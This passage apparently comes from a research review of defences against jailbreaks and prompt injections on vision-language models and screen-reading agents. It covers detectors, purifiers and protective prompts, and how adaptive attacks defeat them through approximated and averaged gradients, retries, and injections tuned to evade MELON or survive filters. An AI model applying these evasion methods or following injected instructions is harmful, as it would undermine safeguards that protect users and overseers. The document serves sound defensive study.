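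Running the mutation check only on suspicious inputs reduces the overhead most. If a first test that takes little compute sends a share *g* of inputs on to the mutation check, the average number of extra answers falls from *N* to *gN*. VALD's first test, which lets 95% of clean images pass, would cut JailGuard's average from eight extra answers per harmless request to 0.4.

Such a combination flags an input only if both tests do. False alarms could then affect at most 5% of harmless images, and about 1% if the two tests made independent mistakes. Their mistakes may not be independent, since an unusual photograph could trigger both. Recall also falls. If the first test caught 95% of attacks and JailGuard caught 88% of those, the combination would catch 84%. An attack that the first test isn't designed to detect, such as clearly printed text in VALD's case, would never reach the second.

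### Detectors that need no extra answers

Some detectors don't generate extra answers. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses CLIP to turn the image and the text into vectors. Small networks then score how poorly the image and text match, how strongly they resemble known harmful concepts, and whether the request has a manipulative format such as role play. The team trained these networks on harmless inputs and artificially altered versions of them, without real attacks, but used some attacks to set the threshold.

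SelfGuard takes 0.058 seconds per check on one consumer graphics card. It doesn't need access to the protected model's internals, so it can also protect a commercial model whose weights are secret. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even when both appeared as printed text in similar fonts and colours, which suggests that it doesn't simply flag pictures of words.

SelfGuard is fast, but it still raises false alarms. It flagged 20.2% of harmless questions that were unusually long, complex or formulaic, about the same rate as JailGuard's on ordinary images. It also flagged 18.3% of harmless questions with alarming words and 6.9% of harmless role play. Making the threshold stricter, from 0.35 to 0.50, cuts false alarms from 17.4% to 0.9% but lowers recall from 100% to 69%. Those two false alarm rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Jing and colleagues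 report, assuming equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs.

A version called SelfGuard-D uses the scores to decide which requests need a protective prompt. Inputs that look safe go through unchanged, doubtful ones get a reminder to check for harm, and those that look clearly harmful get an instruction to refuse. On LLaVA-1.5, about one in eight refusals under AdaShield's fixed prompt was of a harmless request, while SelfGuard-D refused no harmless requests. On the newer Qwen3-VL, the results imply that the two differed by only one refusal of a harmless request. A detector that decides when to add the prompt may therefore add little to a model that already follows the prompt sensibly.

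SALLIE, the detector by Azov and colleagues, needs much deeper access. It reads the vectors inside a multimodal model at the last position of the input, before the model writes anything. For each of several layers *l*, it finds the *k* most similar vectors in a stored collection of about 65,000 labelled inputs and computes the share *p*ₗ that came from attacks. It flags the input if the average over the chosen layers *L*,

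(1/|*L*|) Σ *p*ₗ,

reaches a threshold. This works only with an open-weight model that the defender runs. An open model might also screen inputs for a closed one, but Azov and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

Checking a text of 1,000 tokens took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, depending on the model. Checking an image took 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, not counting the vision encoder. Most of that time was spent searching the stored vectors. On Gemma 3, compressing each vector to 64 numbers cut the search from about one second to less than 0.05 seconds and reduced the stored vectors for images from 10.4 GB to about 0.3 GB. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

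SALLIE's accuracy depends heavily on tuning. On Phi-3.5, its fully tuned version caught all 646 image attacks but flagged 49 of 460 harmless images. Another version, with settings shared across models and only the threshold tuned, caught 630 attacks and flagged no harmless images. On Gemma 3, the fully tuned version also flagged no harmless images, but it missed all 140 injections from one source.

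Azov and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4.1 mini whether an input was an attack. This check needs only one short answer from a separate model and no access to the protected model. It caught about 74% of the image attacks and flagged one harmless image in 460, far better than JailGuard did with eight answers in the same test.

The table applies these error rates to a million image requests that include 1,000 attacks.

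| Detector | Extra answers | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, developers' test | 8 | 880 | 206,000 |
| JailGuard, rerun by Azov and colleagues | 8 | 510 | 130,000 |
| SelfGuard, threshold 0.35 | 0 | 1,000 | 174,000 |
| SelfGuard, threshold 0.50 | 0 | 690 | 9,200 |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5, fully tuned | 0 | 1,000 | 106,000 |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5, threshold tuned | 0 | 975 | 0 observed |
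| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 1 | 740 | 2,200 |

The rows come from three test collections, so small differences between them mean little. The false alarm rate of zero is based on only 460 harmless images, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or almost 8,000 false alarms in a million requests.

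## Tests by attackers who know the defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, whereas its developers would have to show that no attack can succeed. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the testers tried hard to break the defence.

In a strict test of a randomised filter, the attacker knows the model, the filter and the range of random changes the filter may make, but not which changes it will make next.

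### Defences that only hid the gradient

To alter an image efficiently, an attacker follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. A defence can make the gradient useless even though some altered images still fool the model. For example, rounding every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels erases nearly every tiny change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction. Larger changes that survive rounding are harder to find but can still fool the model.

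Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed protection against attackers with full access. Seven relied on a hidden gradient, and stronger tests defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. One filter that denoised photographs before classification had 0% accuracy under these tests. The two defences that did not hide the gradient retrained the classifier on attacked images, and the better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10's small photographs.

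When a step in the defence has no usable gradient, testers can approximate one. For example, a denoiser returns an image close to the one it received, so a tester can estimate the gradient as if the denoiser had changed nothing, but still run the real denoiser to see whether the attack works. The estimate is imprecise, but it is often good enough to find a working attack.

Random filters call for averaging. A perturbation tuned to one random alteration may fail on the next, so the tester judges it by its average effect,

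E[*L*(*t*(*x*))],

where *t* is a random alteration of the image *x* and *L* measures how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants. If a perturbation works under most alterations, the attacker doesn't need to predict the next one.

A defence that makes random changes to an image can look far stronger than it is if the attack used to test it doesn't average gradients over those changes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. ME-Net's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 35% when the attack only approximated the gradients, and 15% when it also averaged them.

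Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of a hidden gradient. One is that allowing larger perturbations doesn't make the attack more successful. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still have a hidden gradient.

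### A detector that relied on fragile attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 of them from leading conferences and got past every one using only well-known techniques, although no single attack would have worked against all 13. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack designed for an earlier one, without changing it to suit their own.

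One of the 13, published in 2019, made the same assumption as JailGuard, that attacked inputs are less stable than ordinary ones. It protects a classifier, which gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. Let Δᵢ(*x*) be the score of some other label *i* minus the score of the chosen label. The detector adds random noise δ to the image many times and computes

E[Δᵢ(*x* + δ) − Δᵢ(*x*)].

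Noise should barely change the gap between the scores on a clean image, but on an attacked image it tends to weaken the false label, so the gap closes and the average change is large. The detector flags the image if the average change exceeds a threshold for any label.

The detector's developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. They also tried attacks averaged over the noise, and most of these failed too. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to the detector's measure, which is high if noise easily changes the model's choice or if the model was unusually confident before the noise was added. Averaging made the attacks steadier under noise but left the confidence abnormally high. When Tramèr and colleagues used attacked images that resembled ordinary ones in both respects, the detector caught none of them, and the classifier was wrong every time.

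The detector responded to a side effect of the attacks its developers had tried, and a different attack didn't have to produce that side effect. A second detector in the group of 13 relied partly on the same idea and also failed. Other researchers had already broken a similar detector in 2018.

Some of the 13 defences still gave partial protection. One used detectors trained on attacked images, and its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another. Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that each idea behind these defences needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can say how much it helps, not that the ideas are worthless.

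### JailGuard and attacks that survive alteration

Zhang and colleagues, who developed JailGuard, ran one adaptive test on its two targeted text mutators, which focus on sentences with frequently repeated words. An attacker who knows this rule can add harmless text full of repeated words to draw the changes away from the attack. The team added such text to 200 text attacks on GPT-3.5 and compared the targeted mutators with random versions that ignore word frequency.

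| Text mutator | Original attacks detected | Adapted attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Targeted insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Random replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Random insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The largest drop was six points, or 12 attacks out of 200. The random mutators, which have no selection rule to misdirect, also lost 1.5 to 2 points, so the extra text must have weakened detection slightly in some other way. Misdirecting the selection rule therefore lowered detection by about four points for targeted replacement and did not lower it for targeted insertion.

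Zhang and colleagues conclude that JailGuard can resist adaptive attacks, but their test supports only the much narrower conclusion that fooling JailGuard's choice of sentences doesn't help an attacker much. The test covered only text. The attacks didn't target the comparison of answers, and no search adjusted them in response to JailGuard's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't tell where the random changes will fall. Attackers couldn't tell this for the random defences that Athalye and colleagues broke either, and knowing the range of possible changes was enough to break them.

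A direct test would use attacks optimised to produce consistent answers across the altered copies. There is good evidence that image attacks can at least survive alteration. For example, M-Attack's perturbations survived cropping in tests of VALD. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports jailbreak images that worked across different models and requests, which contradicts the assumption that optimised images depend on delicate pixel patterns.

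The evidence is mixed. SmoothVLM withstood adaptive patches designed by its developers, and response profiles still did much better than guessing when attackers adapted to them.

An attack that survives the alterations must also produce eight similar answers to get past JailGuard. A jailbreak that works on every copy may still produce eight long answers with different content, which JailGuard could flag for the same reason it flags harmless open-ended questions. An injection that asks for one fixed action leaves less room for variation. JailGuard may therefore detect adaptive jailbreaks more reliably than adaptive injections, but the published test can't show whether it does.

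The closest adaptive result for a defence that compares several runs comes from tests on text. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including MELON, which protects agents that use software tools. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action in both runs. An action that doesn't depend on the user's request probably came from an injection. JailGuard, by contrast, treats disagreement between runs as the warning sign. On Llama 3.3, an automated search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without information about the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of it, because an injection doesn't have to act the same way in both runs.

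Random filters are also easier to beat if an attacker can retry. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images by chance, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it. An attack that survives each of JailGuard's eight copies with probability 0.9 gets through all of them 43% of the time, so the attacker would need 2.3 submissions on average. Limiting how often a user can retry after an alarm would help, at least against attackers who can't easily open new accounts, and it wouldn't cause extra false alarms as adding copies does.

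### Purifiers retested on image classifiers

Researchers have tested diffusion purifiers much more thoroughly, mostly on classifiers. These purifiers are hard to test properly. They pass each image through a large network many times, so computing the gradient takes a lot of memory, and the noise they add along the way makes the gradient unstable.

DiffPure's developers tested the best-known purifier with an adaptive attack that computed gradients using a memory-saving mathematical shortcut. They reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the shortcut gave poor gradients. They replaced the purifier with a shorter imitation whose gradient they could compute directly, and averaged over the randomness. In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy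 was 74.4% against attacks using the shortcut and 46.8% against attacks using the direct gradient.

They also tested three other purifiers. The middle column below shows accuracy under the approximation, which treats the purifier as if it changed nothing. This was the standard test for most such defences at the time. The last column shows accuracy under their strongest attack.

| Purifier | Approximation | Direct gradient |
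|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.2% | 0.0% |

Another defence, SODEF, reduced the accuracy of the classifier it protects. The classifier had 53.7% accuracy on its own. With SODEF, accuracy appeared to rise to 57.8% when tested with the memory-saving shortcut, but it fell to 49.3% when Lee and Kim computed the full gradient.

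The choice of attack matters as well as the gradient. AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than Lee and Kim's preferred attack did. The difference was only about two points when Lee and Kim limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why the approximation is so misleading for diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image close to the original, so an attacker who treats them as if they did nothing still gets useful gradients. A diffusion model makes larger, structured changes even to a clean image, so the approximate gradient doesn't match its real effect. DiffPure's 81.5% therefore reflects a weak test. Blurring and JPEG compression, the filters that take the least computation, are also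 the easiest for an informed attacker to get around. The same study found that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response to the image and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation's effect.

Later tests have mostly lowered the estimates further. *ADBM* measured 45.8% accuracy for DiffPure under its own attack, compared with 51.1% under the attack that Lee and Kim recommended and 71.3% in the original DiffPure report. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) reduced the accuracy of diffusion purifiers by over 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and over 10 on ImageNet compared with earlier attacks, so the length and randomness of purification gave less protection than earlier tests had suggested.

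The worst result comes from DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues published in 2025. *TARO* (2026), which introduces a rival purifier, reports that a recent version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy under it. Denoising depends on an attacker's changes looking like noise, but DiffBreak's changes look more like natural variation in a photograph, so a denoiser tends to keep them. The attack doesn't follow the usual limit on the change to each pixel value, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 46% figures. TARO's own purifier did much better against the attack, but its developers ran the test, and an attack designed for other purifiers may not be the strongest one against theirs.

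Even by the lower figures, DiffPure gives some protection against small perturbations. An undefended classifier usually has close to 0% accuracy under a strong attack of 8/255, compared with 46% for one using DiffPure. But 46% is still far below DiffPure's accuracy of about 89% on clean images, and the attacker can probably keep trying until an image works.

These results only partly apply to multimodal models. DiffPure-VLM and BlueSuffix use the same kind of purifier, so an attacker who can compute gradients through it to attack a classifier could in principle do the same to attack a multimodal model. The attack would need more computation because the images and the model are both larger, and making a model write a particular harmful answer may be harder than making a classifier choose any wrong label. But a jailbreaker can make larger changes to the image than the classifier tests allow.

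Direct evidence is scarcer because the field is young. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 50 papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences, only one of which presents a diffusion-based defence for multimodal language models. The catalogue leaves out purifiers for image classifiers. There is also an adaptive test of denoising on web pages. But DiffPure-VLM and DiffCAP restored a model's normal behaviour in tests where the attacks targeted the unprotected model, which is a weaker test than the one DiffPure first passed on classifiers.

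CIDER assumes that attacked images react more to denoising than clean ones do. Tramèr and colleagues reduced a noise detector based on a similar assumption to a detection rate of zero. An attack that keeps the image's match with the text steady during denoising would evade CIDER, and its published detection rates don't measure how hard such an attack is to find.

### Protective prompts in *The Attacker Moves Second*

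The best evidence on protective prompts under adaptive attack comes from an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which covers text only. Three of the 12 defences it tests change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. RPO adds text that its developers optimised to stop known jailbreaks.

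Nasr and colleagues tested the two defences against injection on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads content that may hide an instruction. They first tried AgentDojo's standard injection, which is the same for every defence. Then they ran an automated search in which a language model proposed injections, received feedback on how each had worked and tried again, up to 800 times per scenario. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, for scenarios where the search succeeded.

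| Model | Protective prompt | Standard injection | Adaptive search | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| | Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| | Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
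| | Sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| | Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

The underlying model mattered much more than the prompt. On the first three models, neither prompt made much difference to the adaptive search, and the prompts didn't do especially well against the standard injection either. The lowest attack success rate, 1%, was on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, which let through only 5% with no prompt.

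Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompts add no robustness. GPT-5 Mini is a possible exception, since spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, or from 60 of the 80 scenarios to about 38, which is a large difference for a sample of that size. However, the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues also expect a larger budget to raise the success rate on this model too.

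Two kinds of automated attack succeeded against RPO 98% and 96% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. This result is relevant to AdaShield's adaptive version and to BlueSuffix because their developers, like RPO's, tuned the added text on a collection of known attacks, and text that blocks all of those attacks may still fail against new ones.

Human attackers were the most successful. More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, each combining a task, a model and sometimes a defence. They saw the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, and could revise their text and try again. They did not know whether a defence was present, so they could adapt only by learning from failed attempts. They still produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

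People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them could try each scenario. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

The competition also ran the same task with and without each defence. With spotlighting, the share of successful submissions fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4 but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The increase rules out any large, consistent benefit across models, but it doesn't prove that spotlighting did harm, because each comparison used a single task and participants varied in skill and persistence.

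The 12 defences did not include the self-reminder or AdaShield, and the injections were in text. Images could make attacks easier, because gradient-based searches work far better on pixels than on words. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) found in *Seeing No Evil* that an altered image could make a multimodal model largely stop using its safety instructions as it answered, so a protective prompt can fail even though it is in the model's input. Images are less help to attackers who can't compute the model's gradients, and a prompt such as AdaShield's, which tells the model to inspect the picture, might catch more of their attempts than spotlighting would. Finding out would require an adaptive test on images.

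### Attackers who know less

Defenders can fairly argue that most attackers aren't researchers with access to the model, the filter and a large computing budget. Many copy a jailbreak from the internet and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, describing separate detector models as limited but useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the detector PIGuard cut the success rate of the standard injection from 30% to 0% and raised the median number of attempts the adaptive search needed from 13 to 46. The search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios, and the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

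Protective prompts hardly raised the median number of attempts an attacker needed. On Gemini, spotlighting and sandwiching each added one attempt. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting added about 15, while the median with sandwiching was 20 lower than without it, probably by chance.

Lack of access is a bigger obstacle for perturbation attacks, which then have to transfer from a similar model. Tramèr and colleagues observed that even the best transferred attacks on classifiers typically succeeded less than half the time. Filters probably lower this rate further, since a perturbation that barely transfers may not survive much blurring or noise. Services that keep their weights secret benefit from this, but attackers of an open-weight model have everything except the filter's settings.

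Keeping the filter secret seems to help less. The search against MELON succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence, by trying variations until one worked. A service could slow such a search by limiting attempts and watching for users who trigger many alarms, but an attacker who can run a copy of the system elsewhere wouldn't have to search on the service.

A filter can also force an attacker to make more visible changes. *Attack as Defense* (2021) describes a detector that, like JailGuard, treats fragility as the sign of an attack. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can evade the detector with a more robust perturbation, but reports that this required distorting the image more, which a second detector could look for. This argument is strong when the attacker has to hide the changes from a person, as with an image on a web page that the user also sees. It is weaker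 for jailbreaks, because the jailbreaker is the user and nobody else may look at the picture.

Making an attack harder deters attackers less when they stand to gain more from it. A jailbreak image that works for many requests has to be made only once, and its maker can share it with people who know nothing about the filter. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, however inconvenient the attack is. That standard may be too strict for a service whose main concern is casual misuse, but it is reasonable for an agent with access to someone's email or bank account, since one successful injection could be worth the effort of finding it.

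Tests with adaptive attacks therefore support using these filters to stop copied and careless attacks, provided that their false alarms are tolerable. They don't support treating the detection rates of JailGuard or CIDER, or AdaShield's low attack success rates, as estimates of how well these defences would work against a determined attacker. Such tests have measured a large loss of protection for purifiers on classifiers, but the equivalent loss for mutation checks on images has not yet been measured.

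## Tests on commercial models and on agents that read screens

An agent that works from screenshots depends on fine detail far more than a model that captions photographs. Prices, form labels and buttons are often only a few pixels high, so a filter that leaves a photograph recognisable can still make a page unreadable. Outsiders also supply part of what the agent sees, since a seller can upload an altered product photo and an advertiser can put text on the page without contacting the user. A user may notice an odd caption, but an agent that misreads a product photo may order the wrong item before the user sees the mistake.

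In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) were the first to test denoising with diffusion models on agents that read screens, using a protocol they call AgenticPure. Earlier researchers had tried JPEG compression, blur and noise. Most of the paper's results are for an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Cleaning a page without losing its text

The agent answered questions from TextVQA about words in photographs. It also shopped on mock pages of 960 by 540 pixels, each showing five products, where it had to pick the one named in the search box.

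The main denoiser in the study, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds noise and removes it again as DiffPure does, but adds more noise in the 15% of the image to which the vision encoder responds most strongly. DC's official version shrinks every input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model works on. This would shrink a letter 12 pixels high and 7 wide on one of these shop pages to about 6 pixels high and 2 wide. To keep the image at its native resolution, Lin and colleagues instead cut it into overlapping 256-by-256 tiles, cleaned each tile and blended them back together. They also wrote a version that runs the diffusion model 4 times instead of 200.

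The table shows by how many points each method reduced accuracy on unattacked images. SSNI, another purifier, estimates a suitable noise level for each image.

| Denoiser | Text questions | Shop pages | Seconds per cleaned copy of a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, image shrunk | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 |
| DC, native resolution, 4 steps | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| DC, native resolution, 200 steps | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 |
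| SSNI, native resolution | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP, native resolution | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Lin and colleagues got the 4.0-point loss by cleaning each photograph 20 times and taking the most common answer. Denoising is random, so a small word may be legible in one cleaned copy and not in the next. With a single cleaned copy, the average loss was 10.8 points, about the same as for the 200-step version scored that way. Shrinking the image is much worse under either scoring method, but denoising's small loss on clean photographs depends on taking the most common answer.

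The vote takes a lot of computation. Making one cleaned copy of a TextVQA photograph takes 1.41 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Twenty copies take about 28 seconds if the service cleans them one after another. The model also has to answer all 20, whereas JailGuard needs nine answers. On shop pages the agent needed only four copies, or about four seconds of cleaning per screenshot.

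The results held up on 1,000 new questions, where shrinking the images lowered the score by 41.5 points and cleaning at native resolution with the vote lowered it by 5.9. They held up less well on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shrinking lowered that model's score on text questions by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than cleaning at native resolution, which implies that cleaning at native resolution still lowered it by about 26 points. A developer would therefore have to measure the loss on clean images again for each model.

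### Altered product photos

In the shop-page tests, the attacker was a seller who wanted the agent to choose the wrong product. The seller could change only that product's photo, shifting each pixel value by up to 64/255 of the brightness range. Changes of this size are visible, but two people sorted the altered photos by product type at least as accurately as the originals.

Shop websites commonly shrink and compress uploaded pictures, which breaks many perturbations. The team simulated an upload by halving the photo's resolution, compressing it and enlarging it again. Five ordinary perturbations misled the undefended agent on 41 of 60 pages before this processing and on 2 afterwards. Three "web-hardened" perturbations, which the team had optimised to survive it, misled the agent on 37 pages before and 31 afterwards.

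To compare defences fairly, Lin and colleagues matched each denoiser with simple transformations that reduced accuracy on clean pages by no more than the denoiser did. The table includes these and some stronger settings. Apart from the accuracy lost on clean pages, the figures are the share of attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Web-hardened attacks | All eight attacks | Attacker knows the defence |
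|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Eight levels per colour | 3.0 | 40.0% | 36.7% | – |
| Noise of 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% | 68.3% | – |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% | 30.0% | – |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 56.7% | – |
| DC, 4 steps | 3.0 | 85.0% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC, 4 steps, more noise | 5.3 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 80.8% |

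DC kept 85.0% accuracy on the web-hardened attacks against a grey-box attacker, while no simple transformation that lost as much accuracy on clean pages kept more than 40.0%. The gap was similar on 273 new pages (83.2% and 44.0%) and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (78.3% and 28.3%). Very heavy JPEG compression came closer to DC but caused more mistakes on clean pages.

DC has two grey-box figures, 85.0% for the three web-hardened perturbations and 87.5% for the worst result from all eight. Adding attacks to a set shouldn't make the worst one weaker, so the difference of one or two pages out of 60 probably comes from the denoiser's randomness.

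DiffCAP did surprisingly badly for a method that had restored captions almost completely in its developers' tests. Like SSNI, it estimates from the image how much noise to add, and neither estimate worked against these larger, smoother changes. SSNI's estimate hardly rose on the altered photos, because a broad change in brightness looks like ordinary picture content. A fixed noise level with the same clean cost as SSNI kept 75.0% accuracy, 18 points more than SSNI. DC's extra noise in selected areas was no help either, since removing it changed the results by no more than chance would. What protected the agent was the general level of noise. (Against changes of at most 8/255 on text questions, DiffCAP did better, with 60.6% accuracy compared with 22.8% for no defence and 87.6% for DC.)

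Lin and colleagues found that a denoiser can't avoid most of the accuracy loss on clean pages by leaving unimportant parts of the page alone. Denoising only the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as denoising the whole page, while denoising everything else lowered it by less than one point. The agent bases its decision on the same few pixels that the attacker changes and the denoiser damages. The same is true of text, where perturbations confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for perturbations of equal area elsewhere.

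### When the seller knows the filter

For the last column of the table, the team optimised the attack through each defence, averaging over the defence's random noise. JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3%, so nearly all its protection had depended on the attacker not knowing about it. DC fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. On a smaller set of 20 pages, SSNI fell from 45.0% to 30.0% and DiffCAP from 25.0% to 10.0%.

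The 57.5% is an upper bound, because a better search might find more successful attacks. When the team ran the search three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart, DC lost another 2.5 points and a purifier with a fixed noise level lost 15. They also varied the attack limit on ten pages. DC's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. It should have fallen steadily as the limit rose, and a flat stretch is one sign of a hidden gradient, but a five-point difference on ten pages could easily be chance.

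The test also favours the attacker because the search used the exact page on which the altered photo would appear, including the four competing products. A real seller would rarely know which products the site will show next to theirs.

Adding more noise to the less important parts of the page lowered DC's accuracy on clean inputs by about two points and raised its accuracy under adaptive attack by 23. That looks worthwhile for an agent that spends money, if the 23-point gain holds under stronger attacks.

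JPEG compression can fail even when the attacker knows only roughly which quality setting to expect. On text questions with changes of at most 8/255, compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against perturbations hardened for qualities between 60 and 95. Adding a perturbation hardened for qualities down to 10 reduced accuracy to 57.1%. Lin and colleagues also cite PRAC, an earlier study of web agents, in which compression cut attack success on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and an attack optimised through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

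### Instructions written in documents

None of the altered product photos contained an instruction, so doing well in AgenticPure says little about text-in-image attacks.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against such injections on three commercial models. In each of 100 tests, a user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and text in the image was meant to make the model call a software tool that the user hadn't asked for. The attack counted as successful only if the model made exactly the call the attacker wanted.

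| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: use only tools the user requests | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then restore the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
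| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The two protective prompts worked well on Claude and Gemini but not on GPT-5.5. The prompt about tools cut attack success on Gemini from 85% to 18% but left it almost unchanged on GPT-5.5, at 46%. It told the model that instructions inside images don't count as permission from the user, and described what an injected instruction might look like. In AdaShield's earlier tests on older open models, the effect of protective prompting also depended on the model.

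In the last three defences, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, first extracts the text from the image. The main model then receives this text with the original image. Marking all the extracted text as untrusted data gave the lowest average attack success rate, about 11%, compared with 20% and 24% for the two prompts. Removing the suspected injections from the extracted text helped much less, probably because the main model could still read them in the image. Leaving them in and labelling them may show the model more clearly which words to distrust.

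Halving the resolution was the best defence on GPT-5.5 and one of the worst on Gemini, perhaps because Gemini is better at reading blurred text. The comparison didn't measure how halving the resolution affects answers to honest questions, but the large loss from shrinking images in AgenticPure suggests it would cause trouble with small print.

Chen and colleagues optimised the injections against the undefended models, with up to 1,600 queries per attack, then added the defences without adapting the injections to them. The table therefore shows how well existing attacks carry over to defended models. An attacker who repeated the search with the defence in place would probably do better. Labelling untrusted text resembles spotlighting, which had little effect on adaptive text injections in three of the four models Nasr and colleagues tested.

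### Signs, posters and smart glasses

An injection can also reach a model through a camera, because robots and smart glasses read whatever text is in view. Users often want them to read that text. Someone looking for an exit needs the model to read the signs, so a filter that removes all text would also remove the information they need.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares strict and loose versions of two defences, a protective prompt and an image filter, against instructions printed on everyday objects. The strict prompt told the model to ignore all text in its surroundings, while the loose one covered only text that was harmful or irrelevant to the task. The strict filter masked all text it found, and the loose one masked only text containing certain keywords. All four reduced attack success on older models such as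 GPT-4o. Masking all text worked best, but it also removes signs that the user may need. The loose versions kept useful text but let more attacks through, because an injected instruction can be made up entirely of harmless-looking words.

A filter that judges meaning might avoid this problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, built one for smart glasses, called TaCo-Guard:

1. Text-recognition software finds each piece of text in the image.
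2. A small language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction.
3. The filter blurs every piece that scores above 0.7.
4. The multimodal model receives the partly blurred image.

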